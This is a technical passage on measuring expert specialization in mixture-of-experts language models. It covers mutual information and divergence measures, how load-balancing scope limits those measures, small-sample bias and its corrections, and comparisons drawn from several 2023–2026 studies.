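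*Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner, 2023) applied this measure to small image classifiers, with the image class as the label. When five experts were trained on handwritten digits without a balancing loss, the table of counts showed that the model used only three. When the data mixed digits with pictures of clothing, one expert took classes from both. The paper interprets a high value as a sign that the experts divide the work equitably. But equal use isn't enough for a high value, since the random and hash routers in the earlier four-router example had perfectly even load and no mutual information with the domain.

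I(E;D) can't exceed H(D), the entropy of the domain labels, so researchers often divide it by H(D) to get a score between 0 and 1. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Let's Scale Step by Step* and describe the score as the fraction of domain entropy that routing resolves. The score for the table above is 0.205 / 0.693, or about 0.30. This differs from the accuracy of guessing the domain from the expert, which would be 80%, because guessing "code" for expert 1 and "law" for expert 2 would be right for 160 of the 200 tokens.

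Kim and colleagues also weight every domain equally, regardless of its token count, so that large domains don't dominate. The p(e) in the formula is then expert e's load on an equal mixture of domains. Load balancing was applied to the training mixture, which may be quite different, so a model with even load in training can have uneven p(e) here.

### The link to Jensen–Shannon divergence

Some papers report the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two domains' expert use instead. For two equally weighted domains this is the same number. The mutual information can also be written as an average of KL divergences:

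I(E;D) = Σ p(d) · KL(p(e|d) || p(e)), summed over all domains

With two domains, a and b, of weight 1/2 each, p(e) is the midpoint m between their distributions. The formula becomes ½ · KL(a || m) + ½ · KL(b || m), which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the example, the midpoint is (0.6, 0.4). The KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.226 for code and 0.184 for law, and the average is again 0.205. The maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

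Normalized mutual information and Jensen–Shannon divergence differ when there are more than two domains and a paper averages the divergence over pairs of domains. Suppose one of seven domains uses experts that no other domain uses, and the other six use the remaining experts in identical proportions. The normalized mutual information is 0.21, while the mean pairwise divergence is 0.29 of its maximum. Papers may also report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, so a distance of 0.12 corresponds to a divergence of only about 0.014.

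### What balancing permits

Load balancing may require a domain's experts to take a share of tokens that differs from the domain's share of the text. Suppose code makes up 90% of the text and law 10%, with two experts and k = 1. The entropy of the domain labels, H(D), is then 0.469 bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats). A router with no balancing constraint can raise the mutual information to this value by sending all the code to expert 1 and all the law to expert 2, which gives them loads of 90% and 10%.

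Now require exactly even load over the whole corpus. The best the router can do is fill expert 1 with code and give expert 2 the remaining 40 points of code along with the 10 points of law. Expert 1 then identifies the domain with certainty. Expert 2's tokens are 80% code and 20% law, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the domain for the half of the tokens it receives. So the highest possible value is

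I(E;D) = 0.469 − 0.5 × 0.722 = 0.108 bits

More experts relax this limit, because the equal share gets smaller and fits the rare domain better:

| Experts (k = 1) | Highest I(E;D) under exact balance, bits | Share of H(D) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.108 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.226 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.379 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.469 | 100% |
| 16 | 0.408 | 87% |
| 64 | 0.454 | 97% |

Ten experts do better than 16 because each expert's equal share is then 10%, which is exactly what law requires. With 16 experts, law fills one expert and 60% of another.

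The ceiling also depends on k, the number of experts per token. With 64 experts and k = 8, every law token must go to eight different experts. At equal load, eight experts receive 12.5% of all assignments, which is more than law's share, so they must also receive some code tokens. This lowers the ceiling from 0.454 to 0.379 bits, the same as for eight experts with k = 1. In general, in a layer with N experts, a domain that makes up less than k/N of the text can't fill even k experts by itself. With 256 experts and k = 8, that threshold is about 3%.

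Uneven load can lower the ceiling in the same way. If code and law each make up half the text but expert 1 must take 90% of the tokens, the previous table applies with its rows and columns exchanged. The ceiling is again 0.108 bits, now out of a possible 1 bit. A badly balanced router may therefore score low because its busiest expert has to process tokens from every domain.

Weighting the domains equally when computing the score does not remove the limit. In the example with two experts and 90% code, the best balanced router would then score 0.357 bits out of a possible 1, which is a larger fraction of the maximum than before but still far from full specialization.

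Balancing load across the whole corpus restricts a large model with common domains only mildly, but balancing it within each sequence is much more restrictive. If each sequence comes from a single domain, exact balance within sequences makes p(e|d) uniform for every domain, so I(E;D) is zero. Routing can still depend on finer categories. For example, if half the tokens in every sequence are punctuation and half are words, and one of two experts takes the punctuation while the other takes the words, the mutual information between expert and token type is 1 bit, its maximum.

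Real balancing losses usually leave the load within a sequence somewhat uneven. For single-domain sequences, I(E;D) is at most the average KL divergence between each sequence's load and a uniform load, because averaging the loads within a domain can't raise their divergence from uniform above the sequences' average. If the typical sequence has loads of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 on four experts, this limit is 0.041 nats, or 6% of H(D) for two equal domains. The limit is loose for short sequences, where chance alone makes the load uneven.

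A score therefore needs a ceiling computed for the particular scheme, domain mixture, N and k. Whether to divide by that ceiling depends on the purpose. In the 90/10 example, a balanced two-expert router with 0.08 bits reaches 17% of H(D) but 74% of the maximum possible under balance. Researchers measuring how well the experts identify domains should use the 17% figure, since the restriction is a real consequence of the scheme. The 74% figure is more useful for measuring how close the router came to the maximum possible under that restriction.

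### Bias in small samples

Even when routing and domain are unrelated, a finite sample almost never shows exactly the expected count in every cell. Mutual information can't be negative, so these random deviations can only push an estimate above zero when the true value is zero, as *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the first-order size of the bias for a table with r rows and s columns and n independent observations:

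bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n) nats

In Bâ's example, an insurance table with three age classes and four claim classes, the true mutual information is 0.0097 nats, but with 100 policyholders the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times as large. For 64 experts and seven domains, the bias is 189/n, or 0.19 nats with 1,000 assignments and 0.002 with 100,000. With 256 experts, it is about four times as large for the same n, so a comparison of two models on a small sample will favour the one with more experts.

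Load balancing can also affect the bias. A poorly balanced layer has fewer active rows in its table, and the rows of dead experts add almost nothing to chance variation. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) recommends an effective number of degrees of freedom in place of (r − 1)(s − 1) when some cells are empty. If half of a layer's 64 experts are dead under weak balancing, the bias is about half what it would be with all 64 active. With a small sample, the better-balanced layer could then look more specialized only because its bias is larger.

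### Shuffling by document

The formula assumes that observations are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. A document about tax law repeats words and stays on one subject, so its tokens tend to use similar experts. A thousand tokens from that document therefore provide much less independent evidence than a thousand tokens from different documents.

If a router sends each of ten code documents and ten legal documents, all 1,000 tokens long, whole to one of two experts at random, it makes only 20 independent choices. The mutual information estimate then has a bias of about 1/40, or 0.025 nats. Shuffling the domain labels token by token treats all 20,000 tokens as independent and gives a baseline of 0.000025 nats. The observed value would typically be around a thousand times this baseline, even though routing doesn't depend on domain. Shuffling labels between whole documents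 keeps each document's tokens together and gives the right baseline of about 0.025 nats.

Subtracting the average of many such shuffles from the observed value corrects most of the bias. Neuroscientists use this method to estimate how much information neural responses carry about a stimulus. In *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, it works best when the true mutual information is low and gives a slight underestimate when it is high.

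Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) used shuffling in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They trained a small English–German model with eight experts in each of four layers and k = 3. Their labels were linguistic categories (lexical, grammatical and syntactic), and they measured one marked token in each of 12,000 test sentences. They summed the router's scores for each expert rather than counting selections. Across 1,000 shuffles by sentence, the average mutual information was between 0.0001 and 0.0004 nats, depending on the layer. The observed values were between 0.021 and 0.115 nats, so chance can't explain them.

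A router can beat a shuffled baseline without having learned the categories. Gopinath and colleagues also trained a model whose router kept its random initial weights. That model reached 0.027 in the layer where the normal model reached 0.115. Token vectors differ by category, so even a fixed random router partly separates the categories. About a quarter of the normal model's value may therefore not come from training the router. Comparisons between balancing schemes would benefit from this control as well as shuffling.

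### Bootstrap intervals and training seeds

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a score would change with different test documents. The researcher draws whole documents at random with replacement to make a new sample of the same size, recomputes I(E;D), and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. A comparison of two models should use the same documents for both in each draw, because some documents are easier to separate by domain than others. Each new sample repeats some documents and omits others, which adds roughly the same upward bias a second time, so an uncorrected interval for a single model is too high. Most of this bias cancels in a paired comparison between models with the same number of active experts.

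Gopinath and colleagues compared a model trained on English first and then gradually on German with a model trained on both languages throughout. In German, the mutual information between experts and domain labels was 0.033 higher for the staged model, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.045. This interval accounts only for the choice of test documents, not for variation between training runs. When they trained both models again from a different random seed, the mutual information was 0.150 lower for the staged model.

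The same caution applies to their test of balancing strength. Halving the coefficient of the balancing loss raised the mutual information from 0.115 to 0.148 in one run and made the load more skewed. A second seed at the original strength gave 0.089, so that increase is only slightly larger than the difference between seeds. Interpreting a difference of this size requires several training runs per scheme.

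### Corrections borrowed from clustering

Assigning tokens to experts resembles clustering, and researchers who compare clusterings have dealt with chance agreement. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, compared random groupings of data points with a fixed "true" grouping. Normalized mutual information rose steadily with the number of groups in the random grouping, so a random grouping with seven groups would tend to score higher than one with three.

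Their adjusted mutual information subtracts the value expected by chance. One version is

AMI = (I − I_chance) / (max(H(E), H(D)) − I_chance)

where I_chance is the average over all random tables with the same row and column totals. Keeping the totals fixed is useful for routing, because the baseline then reflects the actual load of each expert and the actual size of each domain.

The denominator, however, is designed for groupings that ought to be identical, whereas a layer usually has many more experts than there are domains. With 64 evenly loaded experts and seven equal domains, H(E) is 4.16 nats and H(D) is 1.95, so a router that separates the domains perfectly would score about 0.47. If the load became less even and H(E) fell to 3.5, the score would rise to 0.56 with the same perfect separation. Using H(D) in the denominator, or the ceiling for the balancing scheme, avoids this. The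 chance value should also come from document shuffles, since the formula of Vinh and colleagues treats every data point as independent.

### The choice of labels

Splitting a domain into finer labels can raise I(E;D) but never lower it, and the same is true of splitting experts. The raw value therefore depends on how finely a researcher divides the text. The normalized value can rise or fall, since finer labels also raise H(D).

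Pooling texts for which a model uses experts differently can hide specialization. In the bilingual model trained on both languages throughout, the mutual information between experts and linguistic categories was 0.646 nats within English and 0.112 within German, an average of 0.379, but only 0.260 over the pooled text. For instance, an expert that takes grammatical tokens in English but syntactic tokens in German looks less selective in the combined table. Gopinath and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the pooled score, as the training seed determined which language had the high value.

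I(E;D) also depends on how different the labeled texts are. Lasy and colleagues looked at the subsets of the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and found that experts received tokens from each subset roughly in proportion to its share of the corpus. That implies low I(E;D) for those labels. Comparing only two very different kinds of text would produce a higher score, partly because they share so little vocabulary.

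### Balance and specialization at different depths

Kim and colleagues mainly studied how to choose learning rates for large models, but they also measured routing in the model they trained, which has 155 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They trained it with bias-based balancing and an additional balancing loss on each sequence. The measured load was fairly even, and they wanted to know whether this meant the experts had failed to specialize.

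The evaluation used 200 prompts from each of several benchmarks, or all 164 from the smallest, sorted into seven domains: English, mathematics, code, Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese. The code prompts included their reference solutions so that the text contained real code. The metrics were MaxVio over the whole set, normalized mutual information between experts and domain labels, and mean pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence between domains.

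Both specialization measures increased greatly with depth and peaked in the final layers. MaxVio stayed roughly stable apart from a local rise between the early and middle layers, so even load evidently doesn't prevent experts from having domain preferences. Code already stood out in early layers, while the four non-English languages used nearly the same experts as the overall mixture until the last layers, where they diverged sharply.

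The shape of the curve probably depends heavily on the domain labels. Four of the seven domains are non-English languages, and all seven are weighted equally, so the late rise in language routing strongly affects the average. Differences in format between the benchmarks may also affect the curve's shape.

Sampling bias is harder to rule out without a shuffled baseline. In the worst case, if the tokens within each of the 2,164 prompts were so alike that each prompt counted as a single observation, the bias formula would give 0.18 nats, or 9% of H(D). The true bias is likely much lower, but it could grow with depth if later layers route a whole prompt more uniformly. Shuffling the prompts' labels separately for each layer would test whether it does. Because the study covers one model with one balancing method, it can't show which scheme allows more specialization.

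### Wikipedia against code

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found a large separation between domains in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each and k = 8. They recorded the selected experts for 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text (WikiText) and 500,000 tokens of Python code. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two expert distributions averaged 0.258 nats, rising from 0.135 in the first layer to 0.338 in the last. For two equally weighted domains, this divergence equals I(E;D), so the average is 37% of the domain entropy.

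To estimate how much of this could be noise, repeated random samples from a single domain's expert distribution were compared with one another. Their divergence was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ nats, about 8,000 times smaller than the observed divergence. The bias formula gives a similar figure. Each domain produced about 4 million assignments per layer, and with 256 experts the expected bias is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ nats if the two samples together contain 4 million assignments, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats if each does.

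Both calculations treat every assignment as independent, so they underestimate the floor, as a token-by-token shuffle does. This error hardly matters here, because even if dependence within documents raised the floor a thousandfold, to 0.032, the floor would still be far below 0.258. The error would matter when comparing two balancing schemes whose scores differ by a few hundredths of a nat.

Vocabulary is a more serious alternative explanation, since even a hash router would partly separate English prose from Python. Vocabulary differences may largely account for the 0.135 nats in the first layer, where vectors contain little context.

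The per-domain entropies can be used to separate the mutual information from the load term that distorts distance from uniform. Entropy was 0.889 of its maximum on Wikipedia and 0.915 on code, so the average distance from uniform was about 0.54 nats. The mutual information makes up 0.258 nats of this, a little under half. The rest reflects uneven load across experts when the two kinds of text are combined, and some of it may come from experts that mainly serve other languages or subjects.

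Chen and Yao also listed the 64 busiest experts in each layer for each domain. On average, the two domains' lists shared 16.4% of their entries, or about 10 experts. Two random lists of 64 out of 256 experts would share 25% on average, or 16. Chen and Yao conclude that routing actively steers each domain's tokens away from the other domain's experts.

Balancing can produce a low overlap by itself, though. If these two domains made up the whole training corpus in equal parts and the load were exactly even, every expert with above-average load on one would have below-average load on the other. The two lists of top experts would then share nothing, even if the differences in load were tiny. The real training corpus has many other domains, which loosens this constraint, but the 0.250 overlap expected by chance still isn't the right baseline for a balanced router. Overlap also ignores how much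 more load the top experts receive.

A pruning calculation in the same paper shows that the differences are large. The 128 experts most used for code receive 81.3% of the routing weight on code. The 128 most used for Wikipedia receive 38.0% of the routing weight on code, less than the 50% that a random selection would average.

### Information in combinations of experts

I(E;D) is calculated from individual expert assignments, so it can miss information carried by the combination of experts a token uses. Suppose there are four experts and k = 2. Half the code tokens go to experts 1 and 2, and half to experts 3 and 4. Half the law tokens go to experts 1 and 3, and half to experts 2 and 4. Every expert receives a quarter of the assignments in both domains, so I(E;D) is 0. But the pair of experts always identifies the domain, so the mutual information between pair and domain is 1 bit. This can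 happen even if the load is exactly even within every sequence, so an I(E;D) of 0 under sequence-level balance doesn't prove that routing contains no information about the domain.

Mutual information between expert combinations and domain labels is impractical to measure directly in large layers. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts out of 64, and most would appear once or never in any realistic sample. The simple bias correction fails when combinations repeat so rarely. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied a first-order correction of the same kind to activation patterns in ordinary networks. The correction worked when patterns recurred often, but when repeats were scarce it pushed estimates as low as −3.2 bits, even though mutual information cannot be negative.

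A classifier's accuracy can give a lower bound on mutual information without counting combinations of experts. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) gave OLMoE, an open model with k = 8, 80 prompts that asked for code, mathematics, stories or facts. The study recorded how often each of the 64 experts in each of 16 layers ran during a prompt, which gave 1,024 numbers per prompt. A logistic regression trained on these numbers identified the type of task for 92.5% of the prompts it had not seen, compared with 25% for guessing. By Fano's inequality, which relates accuracy to mutual information, this implies at least 1.5 of the possible 2 bits.

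Most of the gain over I(E;D) may come from adding up evidence over a whole prompt. Each expert assignment could carry very little information about the task, but every token has 128 of them across the layers. The prompt set is also small, and prompts of one type may have similar wording. Comparing the result with a classifier given only the prompts' words would show how much the routing adds. Avinash did compare the similarity between prompts' routing with a simulation of balanced random routing. Prompts of the same type were more alike than in the simulation, and prompts of different types were less alike.

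Combinations of experts can also be the same in every domain, like the "standing committees" that Wang and colleagues found. We therefore need to measure whether combinations carry domain information in a given model.

An expert can also use different neurons for different domains. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares the most important neurons for each domain. If only routing depended on the domain, the neurons within an expert would keep the same order of importance across domains, and domains would differ only in how many neurons each expert contributed. The overlap between domains was lower than this allows. When the calculation left out the size of the routing weights, two samples from the same domain shared 68–81% of their selected neurons, compared with 19–37% for samples from different domains. Two domains can therefore use the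 same experts in the same proportions, so that I(E;D) is zero, and still rely on different neurons within those experts.

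## Balancing scope and comparison at equal load

Suppose again that a router with four experts and k = 1 splits a code sequence evenly between experts 1 and 2, and an equally long law sequence evenly between experts 3 and 4. As shown earlier, the load-balancing loss is 1 when computed over both sequences together but 2 when computed over either alone, so a narrow balancing scope penalizes routing text by domain.

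The penalty's gradient on a token depends on whether loads are computed within one sequence or over both. For example, suppose a code token has scores of 0.45 for each of experts 1 and 2, and 0.05 for each of experts 3 and 4. Within the code sequence, the loads are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and their average weighted by the token's scores is 0.45. The loss therefore lowers the scores of the two code experts, whose loads are above this average, and raises those of the two law experts. Over both sequences, every load is 0.25 and so is the weighted average, so the loss leaves the token's scores unchanged.

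### Widening the scope in training

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect in models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. The smallest has 64 experts per layer and the other two have 160. All three models use k = 4 and four shared experts. The models dropped no tokens, so capacity limits didn't affect the comparison. The scope ranged from 2 to 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so lower is better.

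| Model | Training tokens | Narrow scope (sequences) | Perplexity | Wide scope (sequences) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 512 | 8.038 |
| 3.4B | 400 billion | 2 | 7.383 | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15B | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43B | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 128, plus running count | 5.779 |

The wide scope performed better in every case. In the 3.4B model trained on 400 billion tokens, a scope of 128 sequences was enough to achieve about nine tenths of the gain. Raising k from 4 to 6 under the narrow scope, which increases the experts' computation by 50%, helped less than widening the scope from 2 sequences to 8.

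A running count over successive passes differs from a true global count because, as Tao and colleagues point out, it covers only one pass's tokens at the first pass, two passes' worth at the second, and so on. In the 400-billion-token runs, a global batch of 1,024 sequences took eight passes of 128, so the effective scope grew from 128 to 1,024 sequences within each batch and averaged 576. Perplexity was 7.199, almost the same as with a fixed scope of 512.

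A wider scope could help because it includes more tokens, which makes the estimate of each expert's load less noisy, or because it includes more varied text. To separate these explanations, Qiu and colleagues pooled the routing decisions from all devices, drew a random sample of tokens only as large as one micro-batch, and computed the loads from that sample. This recovered 98% of the gain from the full global scope in the shorter 3.4B run (perplexity 8.041) and 91% in the longer one (perplexity 7.214). The variety of the tokens therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

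Even a micro-batch gives a fairly precise estimate of load. A micro-batch of four sequences contains 16,384 tokens, so with 64 experts and k = 4, each expert would receive 1,024 assignments on average. If the tokens were independent, chance would typically move that count by about 3%, but a micro-batch of pure code can move it by far more.

Widening the scope of the loss lowers perplexity more than weakening the loss does. With a scope of four sequences, cutting the coefficient from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, a tenth of the gain from the global scope. Cutting it further to 0.001 raised perplexity to 8.159. A weaker loss still pushes code tokens towards the law experts, though less strongly, and does less to keep experts from falling idle.

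The conflict is sharper when models are explicitly trained to route tokens consistently within each document, as in *EMO* (2026). Those models trained unstably with micro-batch balancing, with spikes in the gradient norm, but training was stable when load was balanced across all devices.

### What the selection frequencies show

For each domain, Qiu and colleagues recorded how often tokens selected each expert. If tokens spread evenly over 64 experts with k = 4, each expert's frequency would be 0.0625. Under micro-batch balance, the frequencies on English literature were nearly equal, and no expert's frequency exceeded 0.15 even on code or mathematics. Under global balance, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics.

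High frequencies alone could reflect a few experts that are heavily used in every domain. The overlap between domains is better evidence of specialization. Under global balance, three kinds of Chinese text (instructions, law and literature) shared many of their most-used experts, but code and Chinese text shared hardly any, which would not happen if the same experts were heavily used in every domain. General English instructions had fewer strongly preferred experts.

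Comparing the two scopes is less informative than it looks because, when each micro-batch contains a single domain, the narrow loss directly targets the expert selection frequencies on the chart. The flat frequencies therefore confirm that the loss worked, but they can't rule out specialization in categories finer than domains. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of specialization relies mainly on selection frequencies and lacks more rigorous validation.

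They also report the top-k score sum, which was higher under global balance in every layer. In layers 17 to 24, it was higher for Chinese literature than for English instructions, and Chinese literature had more strongly preferred experts. They argue that global balance aligns routing better with language modelling, because the balancing loss makes scores more uniform and only the language-modelling objective raises them.

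This comparison is reasonable because the models share a softmax router. But the result could also come from weaker pressure on the scores. In the opening example, the narrow loss flattened the code token's scores, while the wide loss didn't change them. Removing that pressure should lead to higher scores after training, whether or not the router becomes better at sorting domains. The model with bias-based balancing had a top-k sum between the other two, but the sums aren't comparable because it used a sigmoid router.

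### Changing the scope of an existing model

It would be cheaper to compare scopes by training one model and then switching its scope, but the early routing choices persist. Qiu and colleagues tried this over runs of 100,000 steps:

| Scope in sequences | Step of the switch | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | – | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 | 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 | 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 | 10,000 | 7.283 |
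| 512 throughout | – | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 | 50,000 | 7.373 |

Switching to the wide scope after a tenth of the training achieved just over half of the possible gain. The balancing loss quickly fell to the level of a model trained with the wide scope from the start, so a researcher watching only that loss would think the two models had become equivalent. A fair comparison therefore requires a separate training run for each scope from the start.

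Many models also combine scopes. Global balancing slowed the 43B model's training by 5.8%, mostly because devices had uneven work. Adding a micro-batch loss with 1% of the global loss's weight cut the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795. DeepSeek-V3 similarly adds a weak sequence-level loss to its bias-based balancing. A label such as "global loss" or "bias-based" may therefore leave out a second, narrower constraint.

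### Loss and bias at the same scope

Evidence from models trained with the same balancing scope suggests that the absence of an added gradient is not the main advantage of bias-based balancing, though researchers often cite it as the reason for better specialization. For example, *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, describes the bias as giving experts "maximum freedom to specialize".

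Qiu and colleagues trained the 3.4B model with both methods on 120 billion tokens. At a scope of 512 sequences, perplexity was 8.038 with the loss and 8.080 with the bias. At a scope of four sequences, it was 8.167 with the loss and 8.521 with the bias. Scope therefore mattered much more than method. The bias did worst at the narrow scope, even though it added no gradient. The difference between softmax and sigmoid routers could account for the small gap at the wide scope.

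The narrow bias did poorly, probably because each expert has one bias for all text, which can't even out the load in a code sequence and a prose sequence at the same time if they use different experts. Updating the bias from a few sequences mostly makes it follow whatever those sequences contained.

DeepSeek's engineers made a similar comparison while developing DeepSeek-V3. They first charted each expert's load, as a multiple of an even share, on three domains of the Pile for two 16-billion-parameter models. One model balanced load with a loss computed over single sequences, and the other used the bias, updated over the whole batch. The loads differed more between domains in the bias model, which the engineers interpreted as greater specialization.

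The models in that chart differ in both balancing method and scope, so it can't show which difference mattered. The engineers then trained smaller models with a loss computed over the whole batch. At one billion parameters, validation loss was 2.253 with either the batch-wide loss or the bias, and 2.258 with the sequence-level loss. At three billion, it was 2.080 with either of the first two and 2.085 with the sequence-level loss. So models trained with the two methods predicted text equally well when the scope was the same. The domain chart doesn't include the batch-wide loss, so it doesn't establish whether the two methods also produce the same specialization.

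### The routed-token ratio

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, widen the scope over time instead of across devices. They keep a running average m_i of the router's average score P_i for each expert, and use it in place of the load in the balancing loss. With the version they recommend, the two steps for each batch are

m_i ← (1 − η) · m_i + η · P_i

loss = α · N · Σ P_i · (ln m_i + 1), summed over all N experts

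Training treats m_i as a fixed number. The best results came with η between 0.6 and 0.7, so the current batch makes up about two thirds of the average and the scope covers only a few batches.

Chen and colleagues measure specialization with the routed-token ratio p(e|d), the share of domain d's tokens that the router sends to expert e. With N experts, a ratio close to 1/N means that the router doesn't favor the expert for that domain, and they treat a ratio far above 1/N as strong specialization. They compared the ratios for six kinds of text, including arXiv papers, books, GitHub code and Wikipedia, in two layers of a model with eight experts. Their method produced stronger specialization than the ordinary balancing loss, though they note that it also produced mildly uneven loads.

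The uneven loads make the comparison harder to interpret, because an expert that is equally loaded in every domain can have high ratios without specializing in any of them. Some of the sharper pattern could therefore come from load. Dividing each ratio by the expert's overall load corrects for this by giving such an expert a score of 1 in every domain. The result is the term inside the logarithm in the mutual information formula.

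The method may allow uneven loads because it balances the router's average scores rather than the token counts. The comparison of different versions of the method is ambiguous for a related reason: the paper computes MaxVio from average scores in one passage but defines it by token counts in the appendix. Even scores don't guarantee even counts, so a low MaxVio computed from scores wouldn't show that the experts received equal numbers of tokens.

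### Equal scope does not guarantee equal load

Ordinary balancing losses can fail in the same way. Tao and colleagues rewrite the loss, before multiplying by α, as

loss = 1 + N · Σ (f_i − 1/N) · (P_i − 1/N)

If the average scores P_i are all 1/N, the sum is zero and the loss is 1 for any set of loads. The loss can drop below 1 if the busier experts have below-average scores, as in the earlier six-token example. In a theoretical limit with 64 experts of which only 16 receive tokens, the loss can approach 0.08. Widening the scope doesn't prevent this, since the formula is the same for any set of tokens.

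A real model came close to the case with uniform scores. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a 20-billion-parameter model from Microsoft Research with 96 experts per layer and k = 1. In early experiments, the global-batch load-balancing loss approached its expected minimum in both the first layer and a late layer. The loads were nearly even in the late layer, but in the first layer only the scores were. The busiest expert in the first layer received about three times an equal share of tokens, and the least-used one received almost none.

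Adding the bias made this much worse. After 2,000 steps, the least-used expert in the first layer received no tokens, while the busiest received nearly 40 times an equal share, or over 40% of all tokens. The biases had grown large enough to outweigh the router's scores. The Microsoft team avoided the problem by letting tokens use more experts in the first eight layers for most of training.

The example shows that two models can have the same scope and nearly the same balancing loss but very different loads. Its k of 1 out of 96 is extreme, and most current models select several experts per token.

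### The Routing Testbed

Falke and colleagues compared balancing schemes on their Routing Testbed, the Wikipedia test described earlier. It has 32 experts and eight languages (German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic), so each language can have four experts to itself.

Some tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names, occur in all eight languages. To find them, Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token. They left out attention, the part of a transformer that lets a token draw on its context, because the classifier could otherwise use the surrounding words to identify the language of even a comma. The classifier was 79% accurate without attention. They counted a token as domain-specific if the classifier identified its language correctly and with high confidence, and as generic otherwise.

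The reference router sends each domain-specific token only to its language's four experts, but can send generic tokens to any expert. Validation loss was lowest when about half of all tokens counted as domain-specific. At that setting, the reference router gave better text predictions than any learned router tested. Restricting every token to its own language's experts gave worse results than learned routing. Perfect sorting by language is therefore a good target for only about half the tokens, and the specialization score covers only those tokens.

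Two numbers describe each trained router. Routing purity measures specialization, and expert utilization measures balance:

purity = (1/N) · Σ (largest share of expert i's tokens from one domain)

utilization = Σ min(f_i, 1/N)

Both sums run over all N experts. In the layer with loads of 0.4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, utilization is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.85. The remaining 0.15 is the share of assignments that would have to move to another expert to make the load even. Unlike MaxVio, utilization accounts for idle experts, and it is only 0.75 for loads of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

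The main experiments trained a single-layer model with 270 million parameters on 10.5 billion tokens, in 98 configurations that varied in method, scope and strength. The methods were the balancing loss, the bias, Sinkhorn routing and the exact balanced assignment of Lewis and colleagues. The scopes were 1, 2, 8, 16 and 64 sequences, where 64 is the global batch. The strength of the balancing loss ranged from 2⁻¹⁵ to 1. Both metrics settled after 25–30% of training.

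### Comparing curves instead of single scores

With a scope of one sequence, weakening the loss moved the models almost linearly from high utilization and low purity to low utilization and high purity. Wider scopes improved this trade-off, so that models could combine high purity with high utilization. The method mattered much less than the scope, and all four methods worked well when the scope was large enough.

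These curves allow a fairer comparison than a single score for each scheme, which depends on the balancing strength chosen for that run. Suppose schemes A and B both have a purity of 0.6, but A's utilization is 0.7 and B's is 0.95. If increasing A's balancing strength until its utilization also reached 0.95 lowered its purity to 0.3, then B would allow much more specialization at the same load.

A better way to compare the two schemes than giving them the same coefficient is to train each at several strengths, plot purity against utilization, and compare the curves at the same utilization. Equal coefficients don't ensure equal load because, as the opening example showed, one coefficient can exert strong pressure at a narrow scope and none at a wide one. The ranking depends on the utilization chosen for the comparison only if the curves cross.

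This isn't possible for every method. Balanced assignment always gives exactly even load, and neither it nor Sinkhorn routing has a strength setting. The bias has an update rate, but Falke and colleagues found that changing it within a certain range left the balance the same, and outside that range the method soon stopped working. Each of these methods therefore appears as a single point for each scope, which the researchers could compare only with the nearest part of the loss's curve.

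In the testbed, models with a better combination of purity and utilization also predicted text better. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.80 between a combined score and validation loss. It is negative because lower loss is better. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, an ordinary mixture of training text, the correlation between the testbed scores and the Dolma3 losses was only −0.28.

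They conclude that validation loss on ordinary text is too noisy in small models to reveal good routing. That is plausible, but the weak correlation could also mean that separating eight languages is a poor guide to what helps on mostly English text, where domains differ less clearly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Problems with purity

Purity gives every expert the same weight, so nearly idle experts can dominate the score. In a model with four experts and four equally common domains, experts 2, 3 and 4 might each receive 1% of the tokens, all from a single domain, while expert 1 receives the remaining 97% from all four domains. Expert 1's most common domain makes up about 26% of its tokens, so purity is (0.26 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.81. This score suggests strong specialization, even though the expert that handles 97% of the tokens is barely specialized.

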